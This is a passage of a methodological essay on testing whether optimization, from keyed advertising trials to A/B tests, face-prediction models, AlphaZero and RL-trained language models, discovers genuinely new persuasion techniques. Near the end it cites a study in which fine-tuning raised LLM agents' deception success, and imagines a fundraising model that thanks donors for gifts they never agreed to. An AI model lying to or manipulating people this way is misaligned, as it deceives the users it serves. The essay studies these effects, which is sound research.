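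Fitting the provocation to each person is the part of this technique with the weakest precedent. A party newspaper presented all its subscribers with the same enemy on the same day. A preacher who knew his congregation or a swindler with a single victim could be more personal, but neither could do it for millions of people at once. Whether the technique is new or only larger in scale depends on whether people respond differently to provocation tailored to them than to provocation shared with everyone.

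### Measured search before computers

Advertisers were already running experiments a century ago, so an old advertising technique may have been found through measured trials. In a keyed campaign, the advertiser printed a code on each coupon. Readers sent in the coupons for a sample or booklet, and clerks counted the replies to each advertisement. Hopkins preferred to calculate the cost per customer or per dollar of sales, because some advertisements attracted many worthless replies. Where coupons weren't practical, agencies tried different methods in different towns and compared the cost of sales.

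Results could differ greatly between advertisements for the same product. Hopkins tells of a five-dollar article whose advertisement brought in replies at 85 cents each. Another man submitted an advertisement he thought was better, but its replies cost $14.20 each. A third man's version averaged 41 cents a reply for two years, which saved about $110,000 a year over the original at 250,000 replies a year. Hopkins also had returns for nearly 2,000 headlines used on a single product, above almost identical text. He found that people in mail order soon lost their conceit, because they saw from the figures that their judgement was wrong "often nine times in ten".

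This was variation and selection done by hand. It was cruder than a modern A/B test because nobody assigned readers at random, and advertisements in different magazines or months reached different people. Hopkins was also promoting his own trade, and his claim that advertising had become an exact science is hard to take at face value. But the practice he describes was clearly well established, although the publisher of a modern edition credits his book with introducing testing to advertising. Hopkins mentions that the Mead Cycle Company had compared its advertisements for many years before settling on a final version, and that Mr. Mead told him he wouldn't change a word of it for $10,000.

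Some of the techniques that survived these tests puzzled the people who used them. One advertiser couldn't sell a set of books to businessmen at a profit until an expert suggested offering to print the buyer's name on each volume in gilt. With hardly any other change, the advertisements sold hundreds of thousands of books. Hopkins could only put this down to "some peculiar kink in human psychology". Advertisers, like recommenders, can rely on a bias nobody has described, so the difficulty of explaining a technique is not evidence that a computer found it.

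Television producers later measured attention much more closely. Edward Palmer, a psychologist at the Children's Television Workshop, built what he called "the distractor" during the development of *Sesame Street*, which first aired in 1969. As Bridle describes it, Palmer's team put a television showing an episode next to a slide projector that displayed a new picture every seven and a half seconds. The pictures were as varied as possible. Every six and a half seconds, for up to an hour, observers noted what held the children's attention.

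The producers dropped or repaired segments that lost viewers' attention to the slides. Attention to the broadcast programmes averaged around 85 to 90 percent, and by the third or fourth season segments rarely fell below 85 percent. Palmer compared the process to Darwin's survival of the fittest. The process had the main parts of a modern engagement test, including a measured response, a rival for the viewer's attention and a rule for what to keep, but people wrote every segment and made every cut.

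*Teletubbies*, a British programme for even younger children, wasn't based on rigorous developmental theory, according to Bridle. Its co-creator Anne Wood got the idea from a dream. The series still transfixed toddlers, partly by repeating whole sections, which adults found maddening. Nobody seems to have measured both programmes with the distractor, so we can't say which held children's attention better. But if experienced producers could hold toddlers' attention this way by using their judgement, measured search wasn't the only way to do it.

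This history complicates the sceptic's usual reply that advertisers already knew these techniques. If Caples's style of headline caught on because of coupon returns, Upworthy's tests rediscovered something that an earlier search had helped to find. The precedent would show that Upworthy's technique wasn't new, but it would also support the broader idea that measuring human response can uncover techniques. To show that unaided human insight was enough, a sceptic has to look for the technique in a trade that kept no such figures. Even this is a matter of degree, since showmen counted their takings and most would have repeated whatever drew a crowd.

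### What an empty search is worth

How much a careful search that finds no precedent should change our minds depends on how likely it was to find one if it existed, and for persuasion that chance may be low. Hopkins complains that earlier advertisers left no record of their failures, so others repeated them. He also says that some people know the relevant psychology by instinct and that "the most ignorant peddler" uses principles of selling that professional writers forget, but peddlers rarely wrote books. The better records, such as his 2,000 headlines, were kept in agencies' private files.

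A little probability shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the probability, before anyone searches, that a precedent exists, and let $s$ be the chance that the search would find it. If searchers never accept a false match, the probability that a precedent exists after an empty search is

$$P(\text{precedent} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

Someone might start out 90% confident that people had used a technique before. If their search would find half of all real precedents but finds nothing, they should still be 82% confident. If it would find nine in ten and still finds nothing, their confidence should fall to 47%. These inputs are only illustrations, but they show that a reasonable sceptic can remain almost as confident after an unsuccessful search.

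Researchers could estimate $s$ by asking searchers to look for techniques already known to be old, without telling them which those are. The estimate would be too high, because a technique we already know to be old must have left some trace, so the test would exclude the old techniques we are most likely to mistake for new, which are those that left no trace.

A dispute in biology shows how a discovery can look new in the published record while specialists already know about it. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, Anthropic announced that its language model Claude had made a discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The system is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, found in viruses that infect bacteria. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover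 novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic claimed to have discovered the wider system, including an array of repeated DNA and an additional protein, but not the enzyme itself, which earlier studies had identified.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times, reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the array and the protein more than a year before the announcement. The group hadn't published its findings, but it had used Claude for years and had shared drafts and key findings with it. Another scientist, Seth Shipman, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". Anthropic replied that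 it knew of no earlier published work, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to those transcripts.

Both sides could be telling the truth, because a search of the published literature might miss a system that a group in Copenhagen had described in a draft. If Mestre's account is right, his unpublished work is a precedent and the discovery wasn't historically new, though it might still have been new to Claude.

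A precedent also doesn't establish how the machine reached its result. Claude might have reached it independently, information about Mestre's work might have entered its training, or Anthropic's scientists might have steered it. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took his work, and that he now thinks prior knowledge and human direction are the more plausible explanation. Anthropic says 950 agents searched for 21 hours after a prompt to find "interesting new examples" of the enzyme. Outsiders can't easily judge how much that prompt narrowed the search, since the company's scientists did not publish the exact wording.

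The same could happen with persuasion. Copywriters paste unpublished campaigns into chatbots every day. If one of those chatbots later suggests an unfamiliar appeal, searching published advertisements won't show whether a person thought of it first. A useful record would include the instructions the chatbot received and its training data, as well as old manuals.

### Ancestors that are too easy to find

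A determined searcher can make the opposite mistake and treat a superficial resemblance as a precedent. Gizmodo's *A History of Clickbait* matches the evils of the press shown in an 1888 cartoon with modern ones. Its match between "paid puffery" and paid content is reasonable, but it also matches "bad pictures" with captioned pictures of cats, which have little in common beyond being pictures that somebody disapproved of.

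The Nation's *Clickbait Has Plagued Journalism for 125 Years* gives good precedents for attracting readers with scandal, but it doesn't show that anyone withheld a headline's subject to make people read on. It looks more persuasive because it draws on writing from the period. E. L. Godkin, the magazine's founding editor, deplored the popularity of the sensational press and called it a "moral tuberculosis". Another piece describes late nineteenth-century mass-circulation papers that specialized in gossip and invasions of privacy. But a newspaper can announce a scandal in full on its front page. The word "clickbait" covers both practices, which makes it easy to offer evidence of one as a precedent for the other.

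Fishing is a precedent for the human response to pull-to-refresh, since a person casts a line, waits, sometimes gets a fish and casts again. It is not a precedent for a technique that one person uses on another, because nobody arranged the fish to keep people fishing. An overeager searcher could still count it as a match, and the random items in the blind test guard against this. If judges accept fishing, they will probably accept half of the random items too, which will show the searcher that their "yes" is very weak evidence.

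### Lists with no place for a new technique

Instead of searching through history, a researcher might label the techniques in a large sample of apps or messages and count the unfamiliar ones. The count depends on whether the labels allow for unfamiliar techniques. Studies of dark patterns, interface designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, often sort them into named types. Michel and Gandon give an example of a type called "longer than necessary", in which Facebook always shows the button for liking a post but puts the option to report it at the bottom of a submenu.

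Suppose that a platform found an entirely different way to discourage reports. A coder working from a fixed list would have to give it the nearest label or leave it out, and in either case the study would record no new technique. The same thing happens in software that must choose one of $K$ labels for each item $x$, because it divides all of its probability among them:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k \mid x) = 1$$

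A study with a closed taxonomy has no category for a technique outside its list. It can show how common the known techniques are, but it can't identify new ones, so its failure to find any isn't evidence that none exist.

Genome researchers have the same difficulty. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's report on the enzyme system, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that standard software sorts sequences by features researchers choose in advance, so it misses anomalies outside those features. Human experts can notice these anomalies but can't inspect billions of sequences. According to the report, one agent found the new system by reading the DNA directly and noticing unusual repeats. This argument for open-ended inspection holds despite Mestre's objection, because something can be missing from a list and still be familiar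 to a few specialists.

Persuasion researchers could add a "none of these" category to their lists for messages that fit no existing label. A coder who chose it would describe the cue, the response it seems meant to produce and the conditions. Several coders would need to do this independently, because one coder may choose "none of these" just because they are tired or don't recognize the example. If two coders choose it for the same message and describe the message in much the same way, it deserves a closer look.

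Their agreement needs careful measurement because new techniques are likely to be rare. Suppose that two coders read 1,000 messages, each puts 20 in the open category, and they have 10 of these in common. They agree on 98% of the messages, which sounds excellent, but they would have agreed on about 96% if each had picked 20 at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

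$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.980 - 0.9608}{1 - 0.9608} \approx 0.49$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these coders agree moderately on what is missing from the list. Researchers could also test whether the coders notice gaps by removing a well-known technique from the list, leaving examples of it in the sample, and seeing whether the coders set those examples aside and describe what they have in common. Coders who file flattery under "social proof" when the "flattery" label is removed would probably overlook a new technique too.

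## Statistical tests for knowledge that people did not already have

A search for precedents can find only what people wrote down, but researchers can also measure what living people can predict. If a model's predictions of human responses are more accurate than predictions based on everything people know about those responses, the model may have picked up something people did not already know.

To run this test, researchers train a model to predict a response, such as which headline readers will click. They then add every factor that people already know to matter and check whether the model's predictions still help. The *residual* is the part of the effect that remains after they have accounted for everything people already knew. In its simplest form the test is a regression:

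$$y = a + b\,m(x) + c_1k_1 + \dots + c_nk_n + d\,g + e$$

Here $y$ is what people did, $m(x)$ is the model's prediction, $k_1$ to $k_n$ are the known factors, $g$ is a person's guess about the outcome and $e$ is error. The model only rediscovered what people knew if $b$ falls to zero once the other terms are included. If $b$ stays well above zero in cases the model has never seen, the known factors and the person's guess don't fully explain the model's predictive power.

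The most complete use of this test is in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, where Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) asked what in a defendant's face influences whether a judge jails them before trial.

### A model of judges' decisions

An American judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected 51,751 usable cases from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges jailed a little under a quarter of defendants. They trained one model on the charge, criminal record, age and gender, and another on only the pixels of the mug shot.

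The researchers trained the models on 22,696 cases, and most of the published results come from 9,604 others. No defendant appeared in both groups. They left a further 19,009 cases untouched until a journal had accepted the article, because trying many models on the same data can lead to fitting chance patterns in it. The main findings also held in those cases.

One way to score such a model is to measure how often it gives a randomly chosen jailed defendant a higher risk of jail than a randomly chosen released one. Guessing would score 0.5. The two models together scored 0.780 and the photograph alone scored 0.625, so the face accounted for 0.125 of the 0.280 above chance, or about 45%. By another common measure, it accounted for about 27%. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest face-based predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The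 gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

The model might have only rediscovered that judges treat men and women differently, or respond to skin colour. So the researchers paid people to rate the photographs for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists already knew affect how we judge faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Together with age, gender and race, these ratings explained 22.0% of the variation in the model's predictions. Gender alone explained 19.5%, so the four psychological traits added little.

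The other 78% can't all be assumed to be new knowledge, because a model's predictions also vary for reasons unrelated to judges' decisions, and the known factors wouldn't explain that error either. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore checked whether the model still predicted the judges' decisions after controlling for the known factors. Its coefficient, the $b$ in the regression, was 0.70 on its own and 0.62 with every control included. The model explained 3.3% of the variation in decisions, against 1.6% for the known features. Both percentages are small because judges' decisions are hard to predict from a face, but the known features clearly could not account for everything the model explained.

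### Paying people to guess

Researchers can only control for factors they have thought of. Controlling for more factors would never quite settle whether people already had the knowledge, since someone could always suggest another, and people can't put everything they know about faces into words.

Ludwig and Mullainathan dealt with this by asking people to guess. A guess can draw on anything a person notices, including things they can't describe. Participants saw 50 pairs of mug shots, matched for gender, race and approximate age, and picked the defendant they thought the judge had jailed. They earned five cents for each correct answer and learned the right answer after each pair. After ten practice pairs, participants were right 51.4% of the time. Adding their guesses raised the explained share of the model's predictions from 22.0% to 22.3%.

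This control is weaker than it looks. If guesses are a noisy measure of what people know, a known factor can slip past them and turn up in the residual. In an extreme case, suppose that judges respond only to a well-known factor $K$ and that the model has learned $K$ perfectly and nothing else. The researchers' own measure of it is $K + u$, where $u$ is random noise. With enough data, the regression gives

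$$y = 1 \times m(x) + 0 \times (K + u) + e$$

The model passes the test perfectly because it measures $K$ better than the researchers do, even though it has discovered nothing. The ratings of the four psychological traits were fairly safe from this problem, since different raters largely agreed. Guesses barely more accurate than a coin toss are much less safe from it.

The choice of guessers matters too. Ludwig and Mullainathan also showed mug shots to 15 people who worked at a public defender's office or a legal aid society, and collected 360 forecasts. On the same cases, the practitioners' forecasts and the model's each explained about 1.7% of the variation in decisions. Together they explained 3.4%, almost exactly the sum, so the practitioners and the model had apparently picked up different things.

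This result supports the claim that the model had found something the practitioners didn't know, although 360 forecasts from 15 people are too few to establish it firmly. It also means the practitioners knew things the public didn't, so a residual test of persuasion that used only members of the public could easily misclassify a copywriter's everyday skill as a machine's discovery.

### Naming what the model found

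People need a description of the residual before they can search old manuals for precedents. Ludwig and Mullainathan got descriptions by having people compare artificial faces.

They first trained a network to generate realistic mug shots. They then changed an artificial face in small steps that raised the predicted chance of jail, using only images the generator could produce, because without that restriction the picture soon stops looking like a face. In one example, the predicted chance rose from 13% to 41%. The first and last faces in a series differed mainly in whatever affected the prediction, whereas two real mug shots differ in hundreds of irrelevant ways.

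The researchers tried the procedure on age first, because people already know what an older face looks like. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. Then 54 people looked at pairs of faces that differed in predicted jailing. They started close to chance and reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs. When asked what they had noticed, nearly 40% described how well-groomed the person was.

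A separate group rated the real mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with both the model's predictions and the judges' decisions. The researchers then trained a new model on cases matched for grooming and skin tone and produced new pairs, and about 22% of the comments on these described a heavier or fuller face. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 percentage points less often than the thinnest-faced.

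Ludwig and Mullainathan left the naming to outsiders because they themselves might have read their own ideas into the pictures, as people do with inkblots. But outsiders can only name what they already have a concept for, and the researchers acknowledge that their procedure can't produce a new concept that people don't yet understand. If optimization found a cue of that kind, it would remain in the unnamed part of the residual.

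In this case the unnamed part was large. Adding grooming and heavy faces to all the other controls lowered the model's coefficient only from 0.62 to 0.58. Some of what was left may still have been grooming, though, because people disagreed about it a great deal. Two people's ratings of the same face had a correlation of only 0.14. With an average of 10.8 ratings per face, a standard formula puts the reliability of the average rating at

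$$\frac{10.8 \times 0.14}{1 + 9.8 \times 0.14} \approx 0.64$$

where 1 would mean no noise. A better measure of grooming would probably have explained more.

Whether the two features were new depends on the standard. When the researchers asked practitioners how judges decide, the practitioners mentioned nothing about appearance except race. After looking at the mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. This is reasonable evidence that neither idea was common in the profession. But lawyers have long told clients to tidy themselves up for court, so grooming is hardly new. The heavy face is more plausibly new, even though one practitioner noticed it.

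### When the feature stands for something else

A feature can predict a response without causing it. For example, judges might jail scruffy defendants because scruffiness goes with drug use or poverty, which people already knew about. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that neither grooming nor heavy-facedness seemed to be simply a stand-in for substance abuse, mental health or economic status.

Another possible explanation is that judges were reading the face as a sign of risk. A one-unit rise in the model's face-based prediction went with a rise of 0.696 in the jailing rate, and a one-unit rise in predicted rearrest risk went with a rise of 0.610. If risk explained the whole effect, a one-unit rise in the face-based prediction should go with a rise of 0.696/0.610, or 1.14, in rearrests. Among released defendants, the rise was only 0.61. Risk therefore seems to explain only part of the effect,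 although nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released, and police bias may affect who gets rearrested.

The best evidence of causation comes from an experiment in which ordinary people acted as judges. They saw criminal records alongside faces that the researchers had randomly altered, and were more likely to jail a defendant whose face was less groomed or less heavy. The researchers don't claim that this laboratory experiment settles how real judges decide.

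For attention, the most important stand-in is the quality of the content. If a model's unfamiliar pattern wins clicks because it accurately signals that an article is good, the residual is a discovery about readers but not an exploit. To distinguish such a discovery from an exploit, researchers would also have to measure whether readers were glad they clicked.

### Applying the test to headlines

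The Upworthy archive is in some ways better suited to this test than the court records. It contains experiments run from January 2013 to April 2015, and the headlines in each experiment led to the same article, so a model can't pick the winner just by recognizing popular subjects.

Ye and colleagues kept the 17,681 tests that compared headlines, which included 77,245 headlines in total, and left out tests of images because no one can recover the pictures from the archive. They trained models on 12,376 tests and used them to predict the winners of 3,263 others.

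| Method | Winners picked correctly |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.0% |
| GPT-3.5, asked directly | 29.8% |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 37.9% |
| GPT-4, shown two examples first | 40.0% |
| Simple linear model trained on click rates | 46.3% |
| Llama-3 language model trained on the tests | 46.9% |

GPT-4's score roughly measures how well someone could do from the written record alone, without studying Upworthy's results, though it would be an overestimate if those results were in GPT-4's training data. Training on the results added about seven points. That gain is the closest thing to a residual in these figures, but Ye and colleagues were looking for a practical way to choose headlines and didn't control for known cues. The gain might come entirely from weighting known cues correctly for Upworthy's readers.

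Two details make this seem likely. The linear model, which used 256 numbers summarizing each headline's meaning, did almost as well as the trained language model. Training on 20% of the archive also gave an accuracy of 44%, compared with 46% from training on 70%. A few common patterns would produce results like these, while many subtle ones would probably take more data to learn. This is weak evidence, though, because subtle patterns might need far more data than Upworthy ever collected.

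Because of chance, even a model with perfect knowledge of readers would also fail to predict many of the winning headlines. The average headline in these tests had about 3,590 showings and a click rate of 1.35%, so the difference between two headlines has a standard error of about 0.27 percentage points. If one headline's true click rate is 10% higher, a difference of 0.135 points, the worse headline would still come out ahead about three times in ten.

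The faulty random assignment that Matias reported is a further problem, and it matters more for a residual than for a large, well-known effect, because a small bias could produce all of the residual. Anyone running the test should drop the affected months from both training and evaluation.

### Controlling for what headline writers knew

A proper residual test would next add the cues that writers and researchers already knew about. Banerjee and Urminsky did much of this work in *The Language That Drives Engagement*. They measured textual cues drawn from a wide range of earlier research and industry advice, had people check that the measurements captured the intended ideas, and tested which cues affected clicks in thousands of Upworthy's experiments. The cues affected clicks overall, but earlier research and advice did "not always" give useful guidance about the direction of their effects.

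Researchers should use the data to estimate whether each known cue helps or hurts. Suppose that manuals recommend questions in headlines but that questions put Upworthy's readers off. A researcher who controls only for how closely a headline follows the manuals could leave much of that effect in the residual, and a model could get credit for discovering it. The model would have learned that familiar advice was wrong, which is useful to know but hardly a new technique.

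The shape of an effect can cause the same problem. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias found that vagueness can help or hurt a headline depending on the headlines it competes with. A control that assumes a straight-line effect would average the two and perhaps show almost no effect. A flexible model could learn the reversal, which would then look like a new discovery even though it has already been published.

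Useful guesses are harder to collect for headlines than for faces. Ordinary people can't reliably pick Upworthy's winners, so adjusting for their guesses would remove almost nothing. Experienced editors would be better, but Upworthy's editors typically tested only about four of the many headlines staff wrote for each story, so they may have removed most of the weak ones before the test began.

Including only headlines that editors had approved understates what people know. An editor might easily tell a good headline from a bad one but be unable to rank four good ones. A model that can rank them has a real advantage, but the archive leaves out the comparisons in which the editor would have done well. A fairer test would also show readers some of the rejected headlines.

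Batista and Ross have claimed novel hypotheses about what makes headlines work. The strength of such a claim depends on what the researchers compare the hypotheses with, because an idea can be missing from psychology journals and still appear in an old advertising manual. A useful check would be to mix the supposedly new hypotheses with rules from old manuals, remove anything that gives away their origin, and ask working copywriters which ones they had been taught or had worked out themselves. If they recognize most of the new hypotheses, the model that produced them mainly repeated or rediscovered the trade's advice.

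People wrote every headline in this archive, so even a flawless residual test on it couldn't reveal a cue that no person had used. To find techniques missing from human practice, researchers have to compare what people did with what a machine did.

### Comparing human games with a machine's

Chess allows this comparison because people have recorded their games for centuries. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero's play that were missing from human play. The work appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

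AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in that space. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected, and looked for a direction that separated them:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ at every step } t$$

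Here $v$ is the direction that represents the concept, $z_t^{+}$ is the network's list of numbers for the position at step $t$ of the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the corresponding list for a rejected line. The condition requires the chosen line to contain at least as much of the concept as the rejected line at every step. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something. Minimizing $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, favours a direction that uses few of the network's numbers.

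This produces many directions, most of them useless. Schut and colleagues started only from positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves. They then tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

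The novelty test came next. The researchers took 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games, and ran both sets through the network. For each set they calculated the main directions in which the positions varied, and then asked how well those directions could rebuild a concept:

$$N(v) = \min_{\beta} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{h} \Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{a} \Big\|^2$$

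The $u_i^{h}$ are directions from human games, the $u_i^{a}$ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and $k$ is the number of directions used from each. The weights $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the values that bring each sum closest to the concept. The first term is the error in rebuilding the concept from human games, and the second is the error in rebuilding it from AlphaZero's games. A positive score means that the error is smaller with AlphaZero's games.

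In a two-dimensional example, the concept is $v = (1, 2)$ and each source supplies one direction. The human direction is $(1, 0)$. The closest point to $v$ along it is $(1, 0)$, which leaves a squared error of $0^2 + 2^2 = 4$. AlphaZero's direction is the diagonal through $(1, 1)$, where the closest point is $(1.5, 1.5)$ and the squared error is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. The novelty score is therefore $4 - 0.5 = 3.5$. A concept at $(1, 0)$ would score $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$, because the direction from human games reproduces it exactly.

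With two independent directions from each source, we could rebuild any point in the plane exactly, and every score would be zero. The result therefore depends on $k$. Schut and colleagues tried various values of $k$ and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for all of them. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test.

The researchers also compared the two sets of games as a whole by rank, the number of independent directions in each. In layer 19 of the network, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. In layer 23, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions had nearly equal ranks, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans, so more varied positions don't explain the difference.

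This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but rank is a crude way to count ideas. One idea may take up several directions, and some directions may correspond to nothing a chess player would call an idea. A more basic limitation is that AlphaZero's network processed both sets of games, so the "human" directions describe human moves as that network represents them. They may leave out much of what the players were thinking, so a plan that every grandmaster understands but rarely gets to play could look new.

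### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of the concepts to four leading grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

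The four grandmasters' scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. With four puzzles per concept at each stage, they solved five, three, two and one more than before. In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. That is encouraging, but the final puzzles may have been easier, and practice with the format may have helped. A comparison group that studied equally strong moves unrelated to the concepts would have made the result more convincing.

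The players' comments were also mixed evidence of novelty. They called some ideas "something new" and "not natural". But in one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a weakening pawn move, which Schut and colleagues acknowledge is a familiar human idea. They considered a later queen sacrifice, which worked only because of that weakness, to be the potentially new part. They also found that the concepts often combined known ideas in ways that went against the usual human principles. It is hard to decide whether such a combination is new, for the same reason that it is hard to decide whether a message combining several old techniques is new.

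### What a version for persuasion would need

To adapt the novelty score to persuasion, researchers would replace AlphaZero's games with messages produced by optimization, and human games with messages that people wrote without it. Instead of comparing chosen and rejected lines of play, they could use randomized experiments to find which messages changed people's behaviour. A concept would be a direction that separates those messages from the ones that didn't, and its novelty score would measure how much better optimized messages express it than human ones do.

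Above all, the human collection must predate optimization. If it includes web headlines from the 2010s, it will contain the results of many automated tests, and a technique that those tests discovered will look like one that people found. Schut and colleagues mention early work on whether chess players had already adopted AlphaZero's ideas. If they had, a collection of recent games would have the same problem.

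An earlier cut-off date reduces this risk but makes the language less comparable. A collection of advertisements from before 1990 doesn't mention smartphones or streaming services, so messages about them would score as novel even if they used old techniques. Researchers could match messages by product, length and purpose, but they should also score some recent writing that nobody optimized, such as parish newsletters. If the newsletters look as novel as the optimized messages, the score reflects when the text was written rather than whether its techniques are new.

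The opposite check is to remove a known technique from the human collection. For example, researchers could take out every advertisement that withholds its subject and see whether the curiosity headline then scores as novel. If it doesn't, the score would probably miss a new technique as well.

Choosing a network is harder here than it was in chess. AlphaZero learned without human games, but a language model learns mostly from human writing, so its internal directions may be poor at describing techniques that people haven't written about. A network trained only on people's responses would avoid some of this bias, but training it would take an enormous number of experiments, and the source of the messages used in them could still introduce bias.

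Researchers would also have to teach the concept, this time to experienced copywriters. Half could study messages that express it, and the other half equally successful messages that don't. Both groups would then write new messages for an audience that had seen neither set. If the first group's messages did better, the concept would be more than an accident of the data. The copywriters could also say whether they had used the concept before.

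Gaps in the human collection would remain a serious problem, because a technique that salespeople had used only in speech would count as new in a score based on print. Recorded sales calls and training films would fill part of this gap, but companies rarely share them.

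## Second criterion: the technique appears only under optimization

The second criterion depends less on the record of human persuasion, because it compares the same system with and without optimization. If a language model uses a technique only after training against human response, and an untrained copy doesn't use it, the training probably produced the technique.

### The experiment that would support the claim

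Suppose a model trained to raise money for charity starts thanking people for gifts they haven't agreed to make. Comparing the model before and after training is not enough to show that the reward caused this change.

Before any training, they would count how often the model thanked people too early, using the same prompts and the same kinds of donor as in later counts. They would repeat the count at several points during training. If the reward drives the technique, its rate should generally rise as training goes on.

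They would also train another copy of the model for just as long on an unrelated reward, such as writing short sentences, because further training of any kind can weaken habits that a developer has trained into a model. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) shows how misleading the results can be without a second reward for comparison. Fine-tuning agents towards business goals raised the success rate of their lies from 41% to 77%, and fine-tuning them towards honesty raised it to 76%. Both kinds of fine-tuning used dialogues graded for deception. Without the second result, the rise would look like an effect of the business goals.

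Finally, researchers would repeat the whole training run with different random seeds and starting models. A technique that appears in only one run out of five depends partly on luck. Even if three runs all fail to produce the technique, its chance of appearing in any one run could still be as high as 63%, because at that rate all three would still fail 5% of the time. Agreement between different starting models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them learned from much the same web pages.

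A technique could pass all these tests and still have a precedent. For example, salespeople have long used the assumptive close, in which they talk as if the customer had already agreed.

### Emergence and amplification

Training can make a technique the model already uses more common (*amplification*) or produce one the model did not use before (*emergence*). Amplification shows how well a technique works, much as Upworthy's tests did, but only emergence is evidence that optimization discovered the technique.

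Whether we can tell them apart depends on how many messages researchers collect before training. If a model uses a technique in a fraction $p$ of its messages, the chance of seeing no examples in $n$ independent messages is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that an empty sample leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 500 clean messages, the upper bound is 6 in 1,000. A technique that the model uses once in 1,000 messages would be missing from a sample of that size about 61% of the time. Researchers need about 3,000 clean messages to rule out that rate.

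Even 3,000 messages may be too few, because training also generates messages and can reinforce a technique as soon as it turns up. If training generates 20,000 messages, a technique with a starting rate of 1 in 10,000 will turn up about twice by chance. The sample taken before training should therefore be several times larger than the number of messages in training. If none of 60,000 sampled messages used the technique, the upper bound on its starting rate would fall to 1 in 20,000.

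The mathematics behind Facebook's ad-writing model shows why a language model can almost never acquire a technique from nothing. Leaving aside the penalty on length, the best possible model for a score $r$ and a penalty of weight $\beta$ on distance from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each message's new probability is its old one multiplied by a factor that depends on its score, so a message that starts at zero stays at zero.

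But a language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability. Suppose every message using a technique scores $\Delta$ higher than every message without it. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of the technique by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Raising the technique from 1 in 1,000 messages to half of them requires a $\Delta/\beta$ of about 6.9. Starting from 1 in a billion requires about 20.7, only three times as much.

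A more useful question is therefore whether anyone could have found the technique by sampling the untrained model. We can call a technique emergent if it was so rare before training that the untrained model probably wouldn't have produced it in as many samples as training used.

Training can reach such a technique in stages. Suppose a technique has three elements, each of which appears independently in 1 message in 100, so that all three appear together in 1 message in a million. If each element raises the score a little by itself, training can make them common one at a time. If only the complete combination raises the score, training can't reinforce the technique until all three happen to appear in the same message. Researchers who claim emergence should therefore look for partial versions of the technique midway through training.

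### A prosecutor that learned to invent evidence

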